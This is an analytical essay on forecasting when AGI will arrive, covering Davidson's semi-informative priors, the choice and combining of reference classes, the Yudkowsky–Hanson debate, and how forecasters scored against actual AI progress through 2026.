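- The **first-trial probability**, *f*, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It represents how hard AGI looked before anyone tried.
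- The number of **virtual successes**, *v*, controls how quickly failures change that view. A larger *v* means a slower change.
- The **start date** is when failures begin to count.
- The **definition of a trial** can be a year, or an amount of research or computing.

After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is *v* ÷ (*v*/*f* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the special case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1.

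To see the effect of *v*, suppose that *f* is 1/100 and there have been 100 failures. If *v* is 1, the chance of success on the next trial falls by half, to 1 in 200. If *v* is 10, it falls only to 1 in 110, and if *v* is 0.1, it falls to 1 in 1,100. If the true probability had been 1/100 all along, there would have been about a 37% chance of 100 failures in a row. Davidson thinks the failures are surprising enough to justify a larger change than a *v* of 10 gives, but not one as large as a *v* of 0.1 gives, and prefers a *v* between 0.5 and 1.

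When *v* is 1, the same cancelling as before gives a simple formula for the chance of success within the next *m* trials:

*m* ÷ (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

With Davidson's preferred *f* of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. For 2026 to 2036 it is 10 ÷ (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%. The table shows the results for other values of *f*, also with a start date of 1956.

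| First-trial probability | 1956 to 1966 | 2020 to 2036 | 2026 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

(Epoch AI's summary gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his estimate of the chance by 2036. Anyone who puts 4% into the formula as *f* will get about 15% for 2020 to 2036.)

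Davidson uses reference classes to choose *f*, the input that matters most. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Since this list leaves out failures, he cautiously assumes a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to an *f* of 1/300. Three other classes, including famous mathematical conjectures, give somewhat different limits or estimates, and people can reasonably dispute which class suits AGI best. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and favours a range for *f* from 1/1000 to 1/100.

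Past failures lower the forecast surprisingly little. If researchers had only started in 2020, an *f* of 1/300 would give a 5.1% chance of AGI by 2036. Sixty-four years of failure lower that to 4.2%. So researchers' failure since the 1950s is a weak argument that AGI must be far off. To get a very low figure from this method, a forecaster also has to believe that AGI looked extremely hard from the beginning.

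The start date also makes little difference when *f* is small. Moving it to 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also move it back to 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, so the thousands of ancient failures count as only 139 to 220, and the result is about 3%. Without the weighting it would be 0.22%, because a year in the Bronze Age would count as much as a year in the 1990s.

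### Counting researchers or computing instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He assumes the calendar-year result would be right for a field that grew at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research has grown faster, at about 11% a year, judging by published papers.

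At those rates, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as it would in a typical field. In the formula, the 64 years of failure become 159 and the 16 years ahead become 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, almost double the earlier figure.

Faster growth multiplies past failures as well as future chances. So if we count yearly failures from 1956 and set *v* to 1, steady growth at any rate can't raise the result above 16/80, or 20%. A higher figure requires a later start date or an effort that speeds up after 2020.

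The third definition counts each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. To convert computing into research effort, Davidson uses the image-recognition study that Cotra relied on, which measured a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. That is about five and a half doublings, while total research effort doubled roughly once, so he counts five doublings of computing as one doubling of research. Research effort growing at 4.3% a year takes about 16.5 years to double, so each doubling of computing counts as 3.3 years of research growth at that rate.

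There were about 59 such doublings between a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020. If the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million, there would be another 11 doublings, and the chance of AGI by then would be 7%. If it cost $100 billion, there would be another 21, and the chance would be 13%. Davidson's central figure for computing is higher, at 15%, because he also uses estimates based on the brain and evolution and gives half the weight to versions with a much later start.

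These figures need updating because computing has grown faster than Davidson's cautious case assumed. At the growth rate for physical computing measured in the previous section, about 3.6 times a year, the 11 doublings that case allowed by 2036 would have been complete by 2026. Another ten years at that rate would add about 18 more. Counting the first 11 as additional failures and the next 18 as further chances gives a probability of roughly 10% for 2026 to 2036, compared with 2.6% when we count calendar years.

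### Davidson's final ranges

Davidson gives each of the three definitions a weight, along with some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights to reflect that AGI had not been developed by 2020, which shifts weight away from versions that gave it a high probability by then and toward the others.

This adjustment is another reason to reject Laplace's rule. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise used Laplace's rule. By 2020 they would be 94% sure that it was impossible, because the rule gave only a 1 in 65 chance of AGI not arriving by then. With an *f* of 1/300, the 20% would rise only to 23%.

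| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

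The high case also starts most of its counting in 2000 and assumes that spending on computing will grow quickly. The central case reaches a 10% chance in about 2044, according to Epoch AI, and does not reach 50% this century.

Davidson set the weights by intuition. He also says that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final answer to limit the inputs, adjusting both until they agreed. This is a sensible way to catch absurd results, but it also allows a forecaster's wishes to influence the forecast. Flyvbjerg claims that his method bypasses bias by using outcomes directly. This is largely true for rail projects, where the uplift comes from what past projects cost, but there are no such outcomes for AGI. Moving *f* from one end of Davidson's range to the other changes the calendar-year result sixfold, and a forecaster who wants a high or low figure can find a respectable reason for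 choosing either end.

### Evidence that the prior leaves out

One commenter in the discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless, arguing that AGI has no clear "first trial" and that the chance of success on such a trial is no guide to the chance on later ones. Assuming that somebody was as likely to build AGI in 1957 as in 2020 is certainly unrealistic.

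Davidson replies that a more realistic version gives similar answers. This version requires several independent achievements before AGI can arrive, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. With the chance of AGI within the first century kept the same, requiring two achievements raised the probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%. The results stay close because he assumes only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. The probability could be far lower if we knew that several hard and unrelated ones were missing, but knowing that requires looking at the state of AI.

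Ignoring the state of AI is the more serious weakness. Imagine two versions of 2026. In one, AI has not improved since 2020. In the other, it can do everything a human expert can do except for a handful of tasks. Counting calendar years with an *f* of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the following year is 1 in 370 in both. In 2020 it was 1 in 364, so six years of rapid progress have made AGI look very slightly less likely in any given year. (Most of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% by 2036 has a duller cause, which is that only ten years are left instead of sixteen.)

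Counting researchers or computing only partly helps, because the forecast then reflects the amount of effort but not its results. If companies spend ten times as much on computing and get a system that is almost AGI, the calculation counts this as another run of failures.

Davidson lists this as a weakness of the method, and in 2021 it seemed to make the near-term figures too high. AI was then far from AGI, so he suggested that readers might rule out AGI in the next few years. Ruling it out until the end of 2025 lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

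His main defence is that the result is only a starting point, for readers to update on evidence about AI's abilities. They can do this with Bayes' rule, by converting the starting probability to odds and multiplying the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't. A starting probability of 4.6% is equivalent to odds of about 0.048 to 1. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 would raise the odds to 0.96 to 1, or a probability of 49%.

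The prior still matters when the evidence is strong. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 20 raises a 1% prior to 17% and an 18% prior to 81%. The forecaster must also avoid counting any evidence twice. Someone who starts from the prior based on computing has already included the growth of training runs, and can't raise the estimate again because of it.

This defence works as long as the excluded evidence is hard to interpret. Davidson says there is no point in using the method to predict the release of the next iPhone once the company has announced the date. The method is also of little use when people can measure both their progress so far and its speed, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Progress towards AGI is harder to measure. Researchers can measure AI's progress on many tasks much better than they could in 2021, which is a reason to give the prior less weight now,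 but they still disagree about how much further AI has to go.

The prior is still useful for checking an inside view. A forecaster who accepts the calendar-year figure of 2.6% but thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2036 must believe that the evidence from AI itself is at least 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The evidence may well be that strong, but the forecaster should be able to say what it is.

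## Choosing and combining reference classes

Davidson had to decide which past projects AGI resembled before he could calculate a prior, and a different list would have given a different prior. Everyone who takes an outside view has to make a similar choice, and wishful thinking can influence it, even though supporters recommend the method as protection against wishful thinking.

### One event, many base rates

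Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old man is to die within ten years. He smokes and runs marathons. Among people his age, smokers have a higher death rate than average and marathon runners have a lower one. Both rates may be accurate. This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn discussed in 1866. An event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the rates alone don't show which one to use.

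Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main theories of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. His answer is that every probability is conditional on some description of the case, so a man who smokes and runs has one chance of dying as a smoker and another as a runner. The two figures then don't contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell an insurer which one to rely on.

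A common rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The insurer would look for 60-year-old men who both smoke and run marathons, but might find only a dozen. For AGI, the narrowest class has no finished cases, so a forecaster has to broaden it, and could reasonably choose other software, other inventions or other upheavals in the world economy.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares that confidence with several base rates. At the time, 8 of the world's 194 countries (about 4%) had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the count to 26 countries (13%). Counting only the Middle East gives 3 of 18 (17%). Chang and colleagues argue that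 the gap between these figures and near-certainty should have made the analysts hesitate.

It should have, especially since Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. But an analyst could have picked the class of countries that had used chemical weapons in the previous twenty years, as Iraq had against Iran, and that class would probably have given a much higher figure. It is narrower than the other three and looks more relevant, yet it would have moved the estimate further from the truth.

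An insurer with thousands of customers can eventually settle such questions. If two of its models predict different death rates for runners who smoke, it can wait and see how many of those runners die. Nobody can do this for AGI, because there is only one arrival to observe.

### How a forecaster can pick the answer

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that AGI will arrive in the next ten years and finds four defensible reference classes.

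| Reference class | Chance of success in a decade |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build | 3% |
| Famous unsolved problems in science | 8% |
| Technologies that were attracting rapidly growing investment | 12% |
| Skills at which machines had already come close to human experts | 40% |

The average is 15.75%. A forecaster can cite only the first class if they hope that AGI is far away, or only the last if they hope that it is near, and still truthfully say that they consulted history. They may not notice that they are choosing, because the class that suits them is likely to come to mind first.

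Using all four classes reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it, because the forecaster still has to decide how to combine them.

| How the forecaster combines the classes | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of all four | 15.75% |
| Median | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 11.1% |
| Average without the 40% class | 7.7% |
| Average without the 3% class | 20% |
| Weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, with most on the lowest figure | 10% |
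| The same weights in reverse, with most on the highest figure | 21.5% |

To calculate the geometric mean, the forecaster converts each probability to odds, multiplies the four odds, takes the fourth root and converts the result back to a probability. The 40% class contributes 10 of the 15.75 percentage points in the simple average, so the choice to include it matters more than any other choice the forecaster makes.

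A weighted average is the correct calculation if exactly one class is right and each weight is the probability that its class is the right one. That assumption seems wrong for AGI, which partly resembles all four. Statisticians have had the same problem when combining predictive models. Methods that assume one model is correct gradually put almost all the weight on the model closest to the truth, even when a mixture would predict better. Methods that look for the best mixture have done better in tests, but they need outcomes to learn from. Without outcomes, a forecaster's weights are judgement calls, and equal weights at least leave less room for wishful thinking.

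### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AI's reference class

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already arguing about this in October 2005, on a mailing list for people interested in future technology. Yudkowsky held that the outside view could not be applied to when AI would arrive, because it needs past cases that are almost interchangeable with the new one. Hanson suggested a reference class made up of occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing similar had ever happened. Researchers could count how often such events occurred and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that anyone proposing this class already had a good idea of what the count would show. He asked why they should not instead use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N.

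In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) accepted that people may bias their results if they discard data because they know which way it points. But he thought inside views were so often bad that even a crude outside view was usually a big improvement. He compared crude outside views to simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear.

By 2010 there were at least three rival reference classes for self-improving AI. One blogger had put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson had put it among the few occasions when growth suddenly sped up (the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and had calculated that after the next speed-up the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, said that if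 he had to choose, he would put it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, both of which would have proved wrong anyone who expected things to go on as before. He called this exchange of classes "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to claim afterwards that their class was the right one.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people used the outside view to end arguments. That makes sense in the experiments that support the method. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and they said they had usually finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too. The next essay is so similar to the many before it that we can ignore a student who explains why this time will be different. Yudkowsky thought that four events spread over hundreds of millions of years did not justify ignoring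 arguments about how AI works.

In the discussion of the post, Hanson replied that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the conversation. He also said that inside and outside views differ only in degree. He argued that both rely on abstractions, and that Yudkowsky's own, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", needed a track record too.

Yudkowsky is right that a handful of dissimilar events can't justify ignoring other evidence. But Hanson's last point applies to every inside view in AI forecasting, because a forecaster who refuses to play reference class tennis still has to choose what AI resembles. Cotra's model contained no reference class for AGI as a whole, but she still had to decide whether training an AI was more like a human childhood or the whole of animal evolution.

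### One name for many methods

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should stop saying "outside view". The term originally meant reference-class forecasting, but he had heard people use it for at least seven other things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He had heard people call Cotra's model both an outside view and an inside view. By his rough estimate, only 20% of uses involved a reference class.

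Kokotajlo worried that the good reputation of reference-class forecasting was spreading to methods that hadn't earned it. For example, someone might decide that people around them are biased towards early dates, add ten years to their own estimate and call the result an outside view. This forecaster has guessed the ten years, whereas a planner who adds 57% to a tram budget takes the figure from past projects. The forecaster also hasn't considered whether other biases favour later dates.

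Yudkowsky predicted that a ban on the phrase "outside view" would fail because people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". He proposed that a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the examples in the class more than they differ from one another. By that test, most reference classes suggested for AGI are analogies. They can still be informative, but the evidence from forecasts about essays and railways gives them little support.

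Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, disagreed with the ban. In his experience, people usually made clear which kind of outside view they meant. He thought most intellectuals still paid too little attention to such evidence, because detailed causal reasoning is more interesting and makes the reasoner look impressive. He preferred to drop only the word "the", because "the outside view" suggests there is only one. Muehlhauser had recommended the same change in his 2013 post *Model Combination and Adjustment*.

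Garfinkel's example was an argument for early dates that he used to hear often, which held that AI had reached roughly the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive at about the time computers matched the human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had described AI as insect-like around 1990, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had said in 1998 that AI reached insect level in the 1970s, and Rodney Brooks had built a research programme on similar comparisons. Garfinkel concluded that people can easily see insect-level intelligence in a machine if they expect to. Another commenter replied that Bostrom's remark may have been little more than a joke, and Garfinkel agreed that the reference class would matter less as people made the comparison more carefully.

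Another participant said that reference classes were probably no more open to motivated reasoning than any other tool. That seems right for a class with a published list of cases, since a critic can check the list and recount the successes. It is less convincing when a forecaster mentions two or three historical parallels in conversation, because there is no list to check and the forecaster could have picked others.

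### An incomplete model or a biased forecaster

Armstrong (2017) argues in *The Outside View isn't magic* that an outside view can expose an incomplete model or a biased forecaster. People who meet a situation regularly tend to fix an incomplete model by adding the missing factors and testing it against data. Bias usually remains, because data alone rarely corrects it.

His example of an incomplete model is a minister who rewards schools for better test scores. The minister reasons that good teaching raises scores, so higher scores must mean better teaching. An outside view would help, since measures often stop working once people have a reason to manipulate them. But once we understand why schools drill pupils for tests, we don't need to argue about which class the policy belongs to. We can also say when the problem won't arise. A central bank can safely use national output as a guide, because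 no shoe factory is large enough to gain by falsifying its contribution.

Computer chips show how a causal model can reveal the end of a trend. Processor speeds had risen for decades, so extending the trend would have predicted further rises. Muehlhauser's example of an inside view was someone who reasoned from physics that the rises would stop around 2005, and they did stop about then. However, a researcher who later checked the industry's forecasts for Muehlhauser found that engineers had identified the main obstacles in advance and dated them quite accurately, but found nobody who had predicted that the obstacles would stop progress. The industry's official speed targets stayed far too high for several more years.

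Armstrong was less impressed by Hanson's four jumps in growth. He argued that four data points could easily form a pattern by coincidence, and that each jump seems to have its own local explanation. A commenter doubted the second point, suggesting that changes in how innovations spread might connect several of the jumps. Armstrong thought an outside view was more reliable when it pointed to a human bias, because human psychology can explain why the same error recurs in different eras.

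This distinction is helpful for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, but it doesn't show how to correct those forecasts, because past ones have erred in both directions. Armstrong advises dropping the outside view once a model explains the data well, but a biased forecaster would then have to judge how well their own model explains the data.

### What the forecasting tournaments showed

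The best evidence that ordinary forecasters gain from reference classes comes from four tournaments that the American intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each lasted about nine months and had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to a training course of less than an hour that taught them to use comparison classes (reference classes), average several estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases. The scores below use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2.

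| Tournament | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These are real gains for an hour's work, but they are small. On yes-or-no questions, the first year's improvement is like giving 56% instead of 54% to whatever happened. The comparison also leaves out everyone who answered 30 or fewer questions, so it covers only people who kept forecasting.

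How much of the gain came from comparison classes is less clear. In the fourth year, trained participants ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. The 580 explanations that used comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, the best of any principle, compared with 0.49 for explanations by untrained participants. But participants chose when to tick the box, so the difference may partly reflect better forecasters, or questions for which a good class was easy to find. Such comparisons can mislead. For example, explanations that mentioned a post-mortem scored 1.04, the worst of all, probably because people conduct post-mortems after bad forecasts.

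In a fairer test in the first tournament, a third group learned to challenge assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases, an approach closer to an inside view. This group improved by 11%, about the same as the group that learned about comparison classes. So the experiment is good evidence that brief training helps, but not that comparison classes are better than careful thought about the case itself.

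The tournaments also tested only short-term forecasts. A participant asked in September whether something would happen before April could often check dozens of similar past periods, and learned the answer within months. Forecasts of AGI may cover decades. Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considers that the link between short-term and long-term accuracy still needs investigation. The next section covers how superforecasters have done on AI questions.

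### Is a transformative century too unusual to expect?

Some people reject forecasts of transformative AI because the forecasts imply that this century is extraordinarily special. Holden Karnofsky responded to them in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (2021). He estimated a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100 that AI would be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. If that happened, he thought there was at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and if they did, at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these probabilities (2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) gives about a 17% chance of the whole sequence, which would make this the most important century in history.

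The sceptic's reference class is all centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky replied that we already know this isn't a randomly chosen century. If civilisation has billions of years ahead of it, we live near its beginning, when the most important events seem more likely. The economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people built the first programmable computers less than a century ago. He thought it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance. He admitted this was still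 about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

By Bayes' rule, going from 1 in 1,000 to 17% requires evidence about 200 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If we start instead from Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100 and keep Karnofsky's two 50% chances, the starting probability is 5%, which is 50 times what the other reference class gives for the same claim. Evidence with a ratio of about 4 to 1 is then enough to reach 17%.

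Davidson's class is more relevant because it accounts for people trying to build AGI. If all we know is that a railway opened on one of 100,000 days, we should give each day a tiny probability, but that no longer holds once we can see workers laying the last rails. Karnofsky is therefore right that the number of centuries is not a good reason to dismiss transformative AI. His argument is weaker for the galactic part of his claim. He got his 1 in 1,000 by spreading a guess evenly over 1,000 centuries, not from an observed frequency, since nobody has ever observed a galaxy-wide civilisation.

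Economic growth raises the same problem about how far back to look. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and Karnofsky thought the kind of AI he was forecasting might raise that to 100% or more. Such a jump looks very unlikely against that record, and he said this made him especially sceptical of dates before 2036. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and one report's extrapolation of the longer record reached explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. A second report concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. Karnofsky disclosed that both reports and Davidson's came from Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to lead. That is a reason to check whether he chose the longer record because it suited his case, but sceptics can see the choice and repeat the calculation with the shorter record.

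### Rules for choosing and combining classes

These rules make it harder to choose a reference class because of the forecast it produces, and they help readers notice when someone has done so, but they cannot identify the correct class.

1. **Name the classes before computing their base rates.** The forecaster should write down what counts as a member and a success, then look up the figures. This is the only defence against Yudkowsky's complaint that people choose a class when they already know what it will show. Someone who knows the figures in advance can ask a colleague who doesn't to choose the classes.

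2. **Use several classes that differ from one another.** Famous mathematical conjectures and famous scientific problems overlap in what makes them hard, so counting them separately gives that kind of difficulty double weight. If AGI differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the forecaster should call it an analogy and give it less weight.

3. **State the weights and the reason for each.** Equal weights are a sensible default. A forecaster who departs from them should show the equal-weight result as well, so that readers can see how much the departure changed.

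4. **Report the spread.** In the invented example, "about 16%, from classes that gave 3% to 40%" is much more informative than "15.75%", which looks like a measurement. The range of 3% to 40% shows disagreement about a single probability, so readers should not mistake it for an 80% interval.

5. **Let an opponent add a class.** If a sceptic adds one that gives 1%, the average of the five falls to 12.8%. If an enthusiast adds one that gives 60%, it rises to 24.6%. The forecaster should publish the new figure even if they think the added class is a poor one, and explain why. An opponent is also more likely to think of the class that the forecaster had a reason to overlook.

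## Scoring forecasters against what AI did

A forecaster can follow all five rules and still be off by years, and nobody will know by how much until AGI arrives. But people who forecast AGI have also forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and other outcomes that are now known. If they usually underestimated AI on those questions, a correction that moves their AGI dates later could make their errors larger.

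### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

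The experts and superforecasters debated for months, over millions of words, but neither group moved far towards the other's view. The experts still thought AI was much more likely to cause human extinction than the superforecasters did.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about what AI could do. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had put on the actual results.

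| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more on every question. If we divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each question and multiply the four ratios, the results are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But multiplying the ratios assumes the questions were independent, and better language models contributed to all four results, so anyone who underestimated those models was likely to miss on every question. If we count the four results as a single surprise, they are only 2 to 4 times as likely under the experts' forecasts, which is modest rather than overwhelming evidence for preferring the experts on AI.

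The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So the participants weren't simply too cautious about new technology, and a forecaster can't apply a correction from one field to another.

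Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule that extends the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions favored these rules, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a forecaster who expects AI to depart from its trend should be able to explain why.

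The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A better test will come in 2030, because participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

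### Forecasts for 2025

The forecasters in a later survey did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. They were far from typical, since half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

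| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

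The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It missed by 20 points on Cybench, where some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous.

Revenue was a bigger surprise. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion caused part of the error. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. The same forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only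 about 0.6% did.

It's hard to say why this group did better on benchmarks than the tournament's participants. Its members followed AI more closely, but they were also forecasting one year ahead instead of almost three, and had more past scores to extrapolate from. Ajeya Cotra came third, although the growth rate in her 2020 model had been far too low. A person can therefore be very good at predicting next year's scores after making a large error in a forecast that spans decades.

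Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 also predicted higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than those who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI adds that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about timelines. Someone may expect AI to pass every benchmark and still think this is weak evidence of when it will be able to do most jobs.

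### Who was furthest out by late 2026

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and others' forecasts with the next 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

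Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted FrontierMath scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September 2026.

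Revenue again grew faster than people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on national output or employment.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, neither of which requires him to have wanted AI progress to be slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores by expecting a rise from 2% to 4% to be followed by a rise from 10% to 12%. If scores double at a steady rate, the later rise should be from 10% to 20%.

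These errors are hard to explain by motive. Company leaders have the clearest financial reason to name early dates, but their forecasts were only slightly too early. Superforecasters presumably had the least to gain from any particular date, and their errors were among the largest. Better information may partly explain the leaders' accuracy, since they see models before anyone else. Todd's comparison also isn't a random sample of forecasts, and it leans towards mathematics, coding and revenue, where growth has been unusually fast.

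### Ranges that cannot all be right

A forecast's range can also be too wide or too narrow. Carlini (2025) reports how readers of the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's website answered his 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of the questions, readers had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

For one question, readers gave a range for the share of human participants that the best AI would beat in a programming contest. No possible answer fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the readers were certain to be wrong whatever the outcome. A range of 0% to 100% could not have been wrong, but most readers gave narrow ranges. Some put the top of their range below 50%, although Carlini thought that existing AI could probably already beat half the field.

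Carlini found that forecasters' ranges were too narrow on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad. The pattern across questions matters because one surprise can make many well-calibrated people look bad on a single question. It also means that a forecaster who gives a late date isn't necessarily cautious. Someone whose 80% interval is 2060 to 2070 is far more confident than someone whose interval is 2028 to 2060.

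### How an unbiased forecast should move

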